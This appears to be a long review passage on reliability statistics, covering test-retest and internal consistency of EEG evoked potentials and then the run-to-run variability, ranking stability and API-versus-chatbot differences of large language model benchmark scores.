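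Amir, Holbrook and colleagues (2023) explain in *The psychometric properties and clinical utility of neural measures of reward processing* that a generalizability analysis calculates a whole group's reliability coefficient from a typical number of trials, such as the mean or median. If the number of trials varies widely between people, using the mean can make reliability look too high, as it did in the flanker data of Ellis and colleagues. The problem is small in tasks like the one Amir and colleagues used, where everyone sees 30 wins and 30 losses. Both approaches assume that errors on different trials are uncorrelated. Ellis and colleagues checked their flanker data for such correlations and concluded that either approach was suitable.

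### Retests after two months and two years

Mathalon and colleagues' psychosis study was a much larger retest, with two recordings each from 654 people at clinical high risk and 87 community controls. After excluding the noisier recordings, they calculated coefficients for 571 of the at-risk group and 84 of the controls. They leased identical recording systems for every site so that differences in equipment would not add to the error. The second session was due after two months, but half of the at-risk group took more than 77 days to return.

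The coefficients averaged 0.72 in the at-risk group (range 0.49 to 0.85) and 0.71 in the controls (range 0.44 to 0.89). These averages include measures of resting brain activity, which produced both the highest and the lowest values. The coefficients for the evoked potentials alone ranged from 0.66 to 0.78. The auditory P300 to target sounds, for example, had a coefficient of 0.72 in the at-risk group and 0.66 in the controls. The mismatch negativity, a response to an unexpected change in a series of sounds that the person is ignoring, had coefficients of 0.78 and 0.73.

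Several responses were smaller at the second session, which Mathalon and colleagues attribute to habituation, the weakening of a response to something familiar. Their coefficient is a consistency ICC, so a change that everyone shares does not affect it. In the at-risk group, the auditory P300 to targets shrank by about a quarter of the standard deviation of people's scores. Based on the published figures, counting that shift as error would lower the coefficient only from 0.72 to about 0.70. The visual P300 to novel images shrank more, by over a third of a standard deviation, and its coefficient would fall from 0.72 to about 0.67. People therefore kept much of their rank order even though the average response shrank.

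When a doctor follows one patient, a smaller P300 at the second visit might mean that the illness is progressing, or only that the patient has done the task before. A comparison group with the same number of visits would help to distinguish the two.

Habituation differed between targets and novel sounds. Mathalon and colleagues split each task into four or five runs and compared them. The P300 to targets changed relatively little from run to run in the first session but declined during the second, possibly because participants had learned that the task needed less attention than they first gave it. They missed few targets in either session. The response to novel sounds weakened during both sessions but had recovered by the start of the second, so its average hardly changed between sessions.

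The way a researcher splits the trials determines whether habituation affects a split-half coefficient. Odd and even trials come from the same stretches of the session, so both halves contain nearly the same amount of habituation. If the researcher compares the first half of the session with the second, differences in how quickly people habituate will change their ranking between the halves, and this change will count as error in the coefficient. When the speed of habituation is itself the score of interest, Lopez, Monachino and colleagues (2023), in *Stability, change, and reliable individual differences in electroencephalography measures*, recommend measuring it on two sets of stimuli to find out whether the same people habituate quickly both times.

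The evidence over longer intervals comes from small samples. Weinberg and Hajcak (2011), in *Longer term test–retest reliability of error-related brain activity*, retested 26 students after 1.5 to 2.5 years. The size of the error-related negativity correlated at 0.67 between sessions, only slightly below the 0.70 that Olvet and Hajcak found after two weeks, but with so few students the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.38 to 0.84. The timing of the peak was again unreliable, with a correlation of 0.29. For other components, Weinberg and Hajcak cite retest correlations from 0.37 to 0.91 over one to three years.

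A low retest coefficient can also mean that people really changed. Mathalon and colleagues call their estimates conservative because two months is long enough for some real change. Lopez and colleagues argue that scores on a good marker of how ill someone is now should agree closely over a day or a week and less closely over the course of the illness. A single retest after several months can't separate real change from error. A second retest after a day or two would help, because the illness would have had little time to change.

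### One session or the average of two

A retest coefficient may describe the score from one session or the average of two, and published studies don't always specify which. In *Reliability of P3 Event-Related Potential During Working Memory*, Devos, Burns and colleagues (2020) tested 39 older adults twice, about two weeks apart. The participants watched a series of letters and pressed a button for the letter X (0-back), for a letter that matched the one before it (1-back), or for a letter that matched the one two places earlier (2-back). The paper reports both a Pearson correlation and an ICC for each of 30 scores. The table covers five of these scores, all from the study's main electrode, and includes the Spearman-Brown value for an average of two sessions.

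| P300 score | Correlation between sessions (r) | 2r ÷ (1 + r) | Reported ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, 0-back | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Time of peak, 0-back | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Size, 1-back | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Size, 2-back | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Time of peak, 2-back | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

If the scores have the same mean and spread in both sessions, the ICC for a single session is about equal to the correlation. Devos and colleagues report 30 ICCs, most of them much higher than the correlation. Of the 30, 24 are within 0.02 of the Spearman-Brown value, and the other six are within 0.06. Their methods section doesn't name the form of ICC, but the average-measurement form would produce this pattern.

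The difference changes the ratings of some scores. Devos and colleagues rate the reliability of 2-back P300 size as fair, but a clinic that records each patient once would get a reliability nearer 0.36, which is poor on the scale they use (below 0.40). Likewise, the 0-back score drops from excellent to good, while the 1-back score remains excellent at 0.78.

Olvet and Hajcak's paper appears to contain the opposite case. They report a corrected split-half reliability of 0.88 for the error-related negativity and an ICC of 0.75. Without the Spearman-Brown correction, the 0.88 would be 0.79, so the ICC probably describes half of a session's trials. Comparing this 0.75 with the 0.82 for the 0-back task would then probably mean comparing half a session with two whole ones. Mathalon and colleagues avoid the confusion by stating that their coefficients are for one session and would be higher for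 an average of two. Their 0.72 would become 0.84.

### The reliability paradox

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, asked why some of the best-established tasks in psychology are so poor at measuring differences between people. One is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and respond more slowly if the word names a different colour. Experimenters would call this effect reliable because every attempt to reproduce it succeeded in a project that repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories.

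An invented experiment shows how the two meanings of "reliable" can conflict. Suppose 50 people do a task in which a distraction slows them by 50 milliseconds on average, and the measurement error in each person's score has a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds. If the true effect has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds between people, the average effect is about 20 times its standard error, but the reliability of individual scores is only 100/325, or 0.31. If that standard deviation is 30 milliseconds, the average effect is only about 10 times its standard error, but the reliability rises to 900/1,125, or 0.80. Differences between people make it harder for an experimenter to show an average effect, but a biomarker researcher needs to measure those differences.

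Hedge and colleagues tested students on seven such tasks and repeated the tests three weeks later. In two separate groups, the ICCs were 0.60 and 0.66 for the Stroop effect on response time, and 0.40 and 0.57 for the flanker effect. A third group saw large letters made up of small ones. The tendency to respond faster to the large letters was highly robust, but its ICC was zero. The same students' answers to an impulsivity questionnaire had ICCs from 0.70 to 0.91, so the low figures weren't due to the students being careless or all alike. Questionnaire designers choose items to bring out differences between people.

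Hedge and colleagues thought that a task with low reliability might still be useful for comparing groups, such as patients and controls, if the groups differ enough. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that poor reliability also shrinks the observed differences between groups. In classical test theory, the observed standardized difference equals the true difference multiplied by the square root of the reliability. A true difference of 0.8 standard deviations would appear as 0.68 with a reliability of 0.72, and as 0.51 with a reliability of 0.40. Both positions can be right, because a large sample can still detect the smaller difference.

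Researchers can also redesign the tasks. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions that encourage people to process the conflicting information instead of ignoring it. A modified flanker task and a task that combined the Stroop with a similar test both gave reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials.

### Why difference scores are often weak

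Most of the effects that Hedge and colleagues measured are difference scores. Researchers subtract a person's score in an easy condition from their score in a hard one to remove what the two conditions share. This often also removes most of the real differences between people.

Suppose the scores in each condition have a variance of 100, of which 80 is true variance and 20 is error, so that each has a reliability of 0.80. People who do well in one condition tend to do well in the other, and the two scores correlate at 0.70. If the errors are independent,

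true variance of the difference = 80 + 80 − 2 × 70 = 20

error variance of the difference = 20 + 20 = 40

The reliability of the difference is 20/60, or 0.33. If the two conditions had correlated at only 0.20, the true variance would have been 120 and the reliability 0.75.

In real data the errors in the two conditions may not be independent, as in the flanker results of Hedge and colleagues. In their first group, response times had an ICC of 0.74 without conflicting arrows and 0.66 with them, with standard errors of measurement of 24 and 32 milliseconds. The difference between the two conditions, called the flanker effect, had a standard error of only 15 milliseconds, so the subtraction must have cancelled some error that the conditions shared, such as a generally slow day. The ICC still fell to 0.40. Ignoring any overall shift between sessions, these figures imply that the standard deviation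 across people was about 40 milliseconds for true response times without conflict, but only about 12 for true flanker effects.

Difference scores calculated from evoked potentials can also be less reliable than the responses they compare. The depression research that Amir and colleagues review focuses on the reward positivity, a wave that appears about 250 to 350 milliseconds after a person learns the result of a guess. The main score is the response to wins minus the response to losses. In two earlier studies of adults, the separate responses had internal consistencies from 0.71 to 0.91, but the difference had only 0.28 to 0.45. When one of those studies retested people after a week, the correlations were 0.71 for wins, 0.45 for losses and 0.27 for the difference. Many of the reported links with depression use the difference score.

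Subtracting a baseline does little harm to reliability when the baseline hardly varies between people. Hedge and colleagues found that the flanker effect on error rates, unlike the effect on response times, could be as reliable as its parts, because people made few errors when the arrows did not conflict. Mathalon and colleagues also used difference scores, subtracting the response to common stimuli from the response to rare ones, and found P300 reliabilities of 0.66 to 0.78. Common stimuli produce almost no P300, so the subtraction probably reduced reliability very little. Weinberg and Hajcak found a retest correlation of 0.69 for the difference between error and correct responses, against 0.67 for the error response alone. Lopez and colleagues advise researchers to estimate the reliability of the difference directly, since it cannot be inferred from the reliability of its parts alone.

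### The error in one person's score

A single coefficient for a whole group can hide people whose recordings are very noisy. Steven Luck and colleagues proposed the standardized measurement error to measure each person's data quality. For a mean voltage, it is the standard deviation of the person's single-trial scores divided by the square root of the number of trials. This calculation gave the values of 1.28 and 0.56 microvolts for one participant's P300 in the first section. A peak has no such simple formula, because researchers find it in the averaged waveform. They can draw trials at random from the person's recording, with repeats allowed, then average them and find the peak. After doing this many times, they take the standard deviation of the results as the standardized measurement error.

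*Advancing the reporting of pediatric EEG data* notes that researchers can use the standardized measurement error to exclude individual participants or faulty electrodes, which a coefficient for the whole sample can't identify. But researchers calculate it from trials within one session, so it doesn't capture error that affects the whole session.

The standardized measurement error also needs a comparison to be meaningful. According to *Modulations of the P3b effect as a function of bilingual language experience*, it has no general cutoff, because an acceptable error depends on the data set. One option is to compare it with how much people's scores vary. *Anxiety Sensitivity and Intolerance of Uncertainty*, a study of anxiety symptoms, squares each person's error, averages the squares and subtracts the result from the variance of people's scores. This gives an estimate of the true variance,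 and reliability is that estimate divided by the variance of the scores. For a slow positive wave measured 700 to 1,000 milliseconds after the stimulus, the average squared error was almost the same for negative stimuli (4.985) as for neutral ones (4.878). But people's scores varied more for negative stimuli (a variance of 23.195, compared with 12.265), so the reliability was higher (0.79, compared with 0.60).

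Clayson and colleagues apply the same idea to each person. Subject-level dependability compares the differences between people with the error in one individual's average:

subject-level dependability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + that person's squared standardized measurement error)

Suppose true scores in a group have a variance of 9. One participant's single trials have a standard deviation of 6 microvolts over 36 trials, which gives a standardized measurement error of 1 and a dependability of 9/(9 + 1), or 0.90. A second participant's trials have a standard deviation of 12 microvolts over 16 trials, which gives an error of 3 and a dependability of 9/(9 + 9), or 0.50. A group coefficient between the two would describe neither participant well. In a more uniform group with a variance of 1, the first participant's dependability would also be only 0.50, although the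 recording would be just as good.

Noise may be greatest in the people clinicians most want to measure. Amir and colleagues found signs that women with more depressive symptoms had less dependable responses to wins, though the result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Devos and colleagues found that people with lower cognitive scores tended to show larger changes in the P300 between sessions, but this result was also not significant (p = 0.07). If larger studies confirm either pattern, a reliability coefficient from healthy volunteers will overstate the marker's precision in patients.

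### Thresholds and what they mean

Researchers often judge a coefficient by comparing it with fixed thresholds. Lopez and colleagues call values below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or above excellent. They chose this scale because it was the most common in the literature they reviewed. Mathalon and colleagues use the same bands. Hedge and colleagues start "excellent" at 0.80, so they would rate a coefficient of 0.76 as good rather than excellent.

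Other thresholds are specific to a particular use. *Exploring the Utility of the Muse Headset for Capturing the N400* used 0.70 as the minimum reliability when determining how many trials a participant needed. Amir and colleagues consider reliability above 0.80 well suited to studying differences between individuals. Weinberg and Hajcak cite a 1964 textbook for standards of 0.50 for research on groups and 0.94 for diagnosing an individual.

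All of these are conventions, but the standard error of measurement shows what each would mean in practice. The last column below gives the share of randomly chosen pairs of people whose scores would differ by more than the minimum detectable difference, if scores and errors are normally distributed.

| Reliability | Use or label | SEM, in standard deviations of the scores | Pairs that differ detectably |
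|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Group research (Weinberg and Hajcak) | 0.71 | 17% |
| 0.70 | Minimum for setting trial numbers (*Muse Headset* study) | 0.55 | 28% |
| 0.75 | "Excellent" (Lopez and colleagues) | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.80 | Individual differences (Amir and colleagues) | 0.45 | 38% |
| 0.94 | Individual diagnosis (Weinberg and Hajcak) | 0.24 | 63% |

Even with a reliability of 0.80, most pairs of people score too close together for one measurement each to tell them apart. The score can still be useful in research, because a correlation across hundreds of people doesn't require every pair to be in the right order. None of the evoked potentials in the study by Mathalon and colleagues reached 0.80 on retest, let alone 0.94. Weinberg and Hajcak point out that many questionnaires and interviews clinicians use for diagnosis also fall well below 0.94.

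Reliability also limits how well a marker can predict other measures. In classical test theory, the observed correlation between two measures is their true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a P300 score has a reliability of 0.72, a symptom scale has a reliability of 0.80, and their true correlation is 0.50, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.38.

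A reliability threshold is meaningful only if the coefficient applies to the people and the kind of error in question. In Olvet and Hajcak's study, the reliability of the error-related negativity was above 0.80 within a session but below it when participants were retested after two weeks. Reliability also depends on the sample, and Lopez and colleagues point out that a measure may be highly consistent in one population or laboratory and much less so in another.

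Small studies can exaggerate differences in reliability between groups. Lopez and colleagues cite a study that retested children after about six days on a measure of the resting brain's electrical activity. The ICC was 0.70 in 21 autistic children and 0.28 in 26 typically developing children. A study of 280 autistic and 119 typically developing children, retested after six weeks, found ICCs of 0.59 and 0.54, respectively. Lopez and colleagues therefore support calls for each study to report the reliability of its own scores. Internal consistency is easier to report than retest reliability because it doesn't require a second session.

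## Experiments that run the same benchmark again

A person's second brain recording introduces new sources of error, but a model's second run on a benchmark can be identical to its first. Whether the score changes depends on which sources of variation the evaluator and the company running the model have left in place. A retest coefficient for models is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what changed between runs.

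### Why the same question gets different answers

The most familiar source of variation is sampling at temperatures above zero, where one different token (a word or part of a word) changes the probabilities of every later token.

Two runs at a temperature of zero often differ, even though there is no sampling and they should match exactly. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

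The differences come from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three digits of precision, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The answer to one user's question can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but they can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test, a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

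An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a command line. Its score can also vary between runs because search results change, connections fail or time runs out. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, counted any query that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow connection could lower an agent's score.

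Scores may also depend on which company's service runs the model. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, put the same 100 questions about compass directions to one version of GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's service and through OpenAI's. Across 90 runs, the average scores were 83.3% and 84.0%, respectively. The gap is small, but it would rarely arise by chance over so many runs (p = 0.013).

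### What a fixed seed removes

Blackwell and colleagues also tried to eliminate the variation by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the random seed. Doing so reduced the variation for most of their six models. Only a small version of Llama 3, which they ran on their own computer instead of a cloud service, always repeated its output exactly.

Repeating a run exactly helps a developer find a bug or check a colleague's result, but it doesn't show that a ranking is reliable. Suppose ten equally good models each have an even chance of answering each benchmark item correctly, so their scores differ only by luck. If an evaluator runs the benchmark twice with the same seed, on a computer that repeats its calculations exactly, each model's score is the same both times and the retest correlation is 1. With a new seed for the second run, the expected correlation is 0.

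Fixing the seed makes it a hidden facet, so luck that would otherwise vary from run to run looks like a real difference between models. In the invented benchmark from the earlier section, this would raise the rerun reliability only from 0.99 to 1 for the mixed panel, but from 0.93 to 1 for the close rivals.

Another drawback of setting the temperature to zero is that it can change the average score as well as the noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested a coding model called DeepSWE-Preview at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and at zero. With one scaffold, the model solved 31.4% of the tasks at 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Blackwell and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's score on a longer set of direction questions rose from 55% to 59% when they set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed. An evaluator who chooses temperature zero to get a steadier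 score may be measuring a configuration that few customers use.

A cache can produce the same false certainty as a fixed seed, and the evaluator may not know it is there. Some services store each response and return it again when they receive an identical request. In the study of LLM judges, Anand found that 99.8% of the repeated judgments were initially exact copies, which made the variance between repetitions appear to be zero. The identifiers attached to the responses showed that they were copies. A brain researcher would make the same mistake by correlating a recording with itself. Anand recommends that evaluators disclose whether their requests passed through a cache.

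### How far a score moves between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. An agent has to change the software's code, and automated tests check whether the change works. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

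The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. It was never lower at temperature zero than at the recommended setting, and sometimes higher.

Small differences between runs can grow over a long task. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a model had to add a feature to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Its reasoning was identical in both runs for the first 93 tokens. Then it planned to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task. A temperature of zero delayed such splits but did not prevent them. For DeepSWE-Preview with one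 scaffold, the median position of the first difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th, which is still early in a long task.

The standard deviation between runs is the standard error of measurement for a rerun. When this standard deviation is at its median of 1.5 points, the minimum detectable difference between two agents with one run each is 4.2 points. A 3-point improvement based on single runs could therefore be due to chance, even on the same 500 tasks.

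Averaging several runs helps, but small improvements are detectable only with many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. They require an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, which is a stricter condition than the minimum detectable difference. With 9 runs of each agent, the minimum detectable difference is 1.4 points, and an agent that is really 2 points better will usually lead by more than that.

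Simple questions with short answers need fewer repetitions. Blackwell and colleagues used a prediction interval, the range that should contain the average of a new set of runs 95% of the time. With the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, they rarely needed more than three runs to make this range narrower than 1 point. For most of their models, the benchmark with 5,760 questions needed no more runs than the one with 100, because luck on individual questions averages out over a longer test.

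The same averaging can hide how unsteady the individual answers are. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times and scored it on a quality index from 0 to 100. The index averaged 67.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet on 16 of the 32 scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others, and these gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the index.

*WatchPoint* (2026) compared two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature zero. The sets came from experimental conditions that differed only in what happened after a first attempt failed. Of 980 coding tasks, 113 passed in one set and failed in the other. If a change in either direction is equally likely, 113 changes would typically move the total by about 11 tasks (the square root of 113), or 1.1 percentage points. Changes in opposite directions cancel less completely in small groups of tasks. In the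 most extreme of 50 projects, which had about 20 tasks each, the pass rate fell from 30% to 0%. Scores for single categories of a benchmark can therefore be far noisier than the total.

Customers may care more about individual tasks than the total score. With the second scaffold, DeepSWE-Preview solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

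### Whether the ranking repeats

These standard deviations alone don't show whether a ranking would repeat, because that also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can optimise whole applications, ran eight agents through every task three times and published the scores for each round, so the rankings can be compared across rounds.

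| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4-Preview | 34.6 | 32.7 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27.9 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.4 | 22.2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.2 | 20.1 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.5 | 19.8 | 21.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.3 | 19.9 | 14.2 |
| Hy3 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 12.2 |

The same agents came first, second and last in every round. Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash swapped third and fourth place, and the three agents below them also changed order. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs keep their order, ranged from 0.79 to 0.86 between rounds.

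With agents as the object of measurement, the one-way ICC for a single round of these scores is about 0.90. The standard error of measurement is about 2.5 points, and the minimum detectable difference is about 6.8 points. For the five agents ranked third to seventh, the ICC is only about 0.66, although the noise is nearly the same. Both ICCs are rough estimates because they come from few agents. The 0.90 is higher than the 0.66 to 0.78 that Mathalon and colleagues found for evoked potentials, but it doesn't show that benchmarks are the better instrument, because the agents differed widely in ability and every round used the same tasks.

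Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, found more reason to distrust single runs. They gave eight models 105 mathematics problems in English and in Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They ran each of these four conditions three times at a temperature of 0.7, which produced 12 single-run rankings. Ten of the 12 put at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs in the same condition.

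That criterion is strict because eight models form 28 pairs, and a single swap between two nearly equal models is enough for a ranking to fail. Across all conditions, the top two models, Grok-4 and o3-mini, scored 79.7% and 77.5%, a gap that was not statistically significant. Larger gaps were stable. Using three runs instead of one never changed whether a model differed significantly from the baseline model.

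The comparison also cannot show how many runs are enough. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues treat the three-run ranking as the truth and report that averaging three runs removes all the inversions, but this result is guaranteed because they are comparing the three-run ranking with itself. Their estimate that two runs remove about 83% of the inversions is also affected, because those two runs supply two-thirds of the data in the reference ranking. Even a single run supplies one-third, so it would probably agree less well with a ranking from entirely new runs. A fair test would compare separate sets of runs, as the rounds of *Accelerate Bench* do.

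Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues also report that the average standard error of a score fell by only 5%, from 0.0288 with one run to 0.0273 with three. If the runs are independent, it should fall by 42%, to 0.0166. They write that the error declines roughly with the square root of the number of runs, which does not fit their own figures. The figures may instead describe the spread of single runs, which extra runs make easier to estimate but don't reduce. The 5% reduction is therefore weak evidence that repetition does little for precision.

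### Intraclass correlations over questions

Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues also report ICCs from 0.48 to 0.86, with an average of 0.68. These measure something different from the 0.90 for *Accelerate Bench*. The researchers calculated a separate ICC for each of the 32 combinations of model, language and prompt, with the 105 problems as the objects of measurement, so none of them is a comparison between models. A high value means that a model tends to get the same problems right each time.

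Mustahsan and colleagues use an ICC of this kind too, with up to 64 runs per question. They tested agents on GAIA, which has questions at three levels of difficulty that call for reasoning, calculation and tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. Their coefficient is

question ICC = variance between questions ÷ (variance between questions + variance within questions)

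The variance between questions comes from differences in how often the model gets each question right, and the variance within questions comes from inconsistent answers to the same question.

A model's question ICC can be zero even when its score is quite precise. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 items correctly. All items are equally hard for it, so the variance between questions is zero and so is the ICC. But the standard error of its score is only √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points. If ten such models had different chances of success, with a standard deviation of 6 points, each would still have a question ICC of zero, but a single run would rank them with a reliability of about 0.94.

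For answers marked right or wrong, the question ICC can be converted into an error in points. If p is the model's average success rate, the total variance of single answers is p × (1 − p), and the ICC is the share of it that lies between questions. The rest is run-to-run luck, so

standard error of a rerun = √(p × (1 − p) × (1 − question ICC) ÷ number of questions)

A model that solves 60% of the 105 mathematics problems and has the average ICC of 0.68 would have an error of 2.7 points, close to the 2.9 points that Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues report for one run.

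The table applies the formula to the GAIA results of Mustahsan and colleagues for GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search.

| GAIA level | Questions | Score, GPT-4o | Score, GPT-5 | Question ICC, GPT-4o | Question ICC, GPT-5 | Rerun error, GPT-4o (points) | Rerun error, GPT-5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 62.3% | 0.561 | 0.774 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 54.2% | 0.662 | 0.745 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
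| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 44.2% | 0.304 | 0.629 | 4.1 | 5.9 |

On Level 3, GPT-5's ICC was twice GPT-4o's. Mustahsan and colleagues describe this as a dramatic improvement in consistency, although GPT-5's score varies more from run to run. GPT-4o failed nearly every question, so its score was close to zero and had little room to vary. Its low ICC reflects both how little the questions differed in difficulty for it and how inconsistent its answers were.

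Mustahsan and colleagues argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises, but their FRAMES results are a counterexample. GPT-5 with search scored 77.3%, against 63.5% for GPT-4o with search, yet its ICC was lower, at 0.496 against 0.735. By the formula above, the standard error of a single run was 4.2 points for GPT-5 and 3.5 for GPT-4o. Averaged over 64 runs, the gap of 13.8 points has a run-to-run standard error of about 0.7, so luck in the runs cannot explain GPT-5's lead on these 50 questions. The ICC fell partly because GPT-5's answers were less consistent and partly because the variance between questions halved, as expected when a model gets most of them right.

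The question ICC is the right statistic when the purpose is to tell items apart. *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, a 2025 study, used GPT-4 to classify texts about protests and repeated the task 25 times. The ICC was 0.934 for whether police were present and 0.518 for the size of the protest. The researchers wanted to know how the texts differed, so the low ICC for protest size is a reason to distrust the data on size from a single run.

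### Why the coefficient falls as runs accumulate

For GPT-4o on Level 2 of GAIA, the ICC fell from 0.706 with two runs to 0.662 with 64, and all the other GAIA coefficients fell too. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the decline to regression to the mean, because estimates from few runs exaggerate the variance between questions. They conclude that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 runs on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest, and they recommend choosing the number of runs accordingly.

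Most of the decline comes from their formula. To estimate the variance between questions, they take each question's average score over the runs and calculate the variance of those averages. An average over a few runs still contains luck, so with T runs per question,

variance of the averages = variance between questions + variance within questions ÷ T

The usual estimator of a one-way ICC subtracts the last term. Mustahsan and colleagues leave it in their formula, and their appendix, which defines the variance within questions, does not correct for it. The term is large with two runs and almost disappears with 64.

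This explanation can be checked by calculating from the 64-run coefficients what the uncorrected formula should give with fewer runs.

| Runs per question | Level 2, reported | Level 2, predicted | Level 3, reported | Level 3, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.710 | 0.428 | 0.479 |
| 4 | 0.689 | 0.687 | 0.382 | 0.402 |
| 8 | 0.675 | 0.674 | 0.341 | 0.353 |

These figures are for GPT-4o. The predictions match the reported values very closely on Level 2 and less closely on Level 3, which has only 26 questions. For GPT-5, the predictions for two, four and eight runs are within 0.01 of the reported values on all three levels.

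The correction lowers the two-run estimate for Level 2 from 0.706 to about 0.655, almost the same as the corrected 64-run value of 0.660. Extra runs would still make the estimate more precise, but they would no longer steadily lower it. The number of runs at which the published coefficients level off is therefore a poor guide to how many runs an evaluation needs.

A better guide is the variance of the score itself, for which Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula:

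variance of a model's average score = variance between questions ÷ number of questions + variance within questions ÷ (number of questions × runs per question)

Extra runs reduce only the second term. After 64 runs, random variation in GPT-4o's answers contributed only about 0.5 points of error to its Level 1 score. The 95% confidence interval was still 14.0% to 31.4%, because the 53 questions are a small sample of the questions the benchmark could have included. If an evaluator can collect 400 answers and the variance between questions is five times the variance within them, asking 100 questions four times gives a standard error 68% lower than asking 10 questions 40 times. The formula applies to one model's absolute score, not to a comparison of models on the same questions.

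### The same questions through an API and a chatbot

Most evaluators send their questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets software communicate with a model directly, but most people use a chatbot on a website or in an app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. They took questions from nine benchmarks and ran each one five times through the API and five times through the chatbot, sending the requests to both within seconds of each other. They opened a new chat for each question and turned off memory and other personal settings.

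Two runs through the API gave the same result on a question, right both times or wrong both times, in 96.9% of comparisons, and two runs through the chatbots did so in 94.8%. Wang, Baumann and colleagues call this test-retest agreement, but it is not a reliability coefficient. High scores alone produce high agreement. If a model had a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, two runs would agree 94% of the time, even though its mistakes fell on different questions in every run and its question ICC was zero.

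Agreement can still be converted into an error in points, because the variance within questions is half the rate of disagreement. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the average agreement rates correspond to rerun errors of about 0.9 points for the API and 1.1 for the chatbots. Some combinations were much less consistent. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, GPT 5.4 Thinking's agreement was 95.9% through the API but 77.5% through the chatbot, and its score was 94.0% through the API but 75.0% through the chatbot.

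Scores averaged 3.4 points higher through the API. Repeating the benchmark through only one route would not reveal this gap, because it affects every run through that route. Similarly, the timing of the correct-response wave in Olvet and Hajcak's study showed good agreement within a session but none between sessions two weeks apart.

The route also affected the rankings. The average rank correlation between the API scores and the chatbot scores was only 0.52. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which the systems' API scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. On MMLU, where the standard deviation was 1.2 points, the correlation was 0.11. Small disturbances can reorder systems whose scores are so close, and some of the reordering may be chance variation between runs. An evaluator could estimate how much by calculating the same rank correlation between two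 sets of runs through the API alone.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. Chatbot companies add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to each conversation. For the five systems they could test, adding publicly circulated versions of these instructions to the API requests lowered agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chatbots' level. The average accuracy gap, regardless of direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature made no significant difference to accuracy in their tests. The companies don't disclose exactly which model answers each chatbot request, so part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models.

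## Studies that split or resample a benchmark's questions

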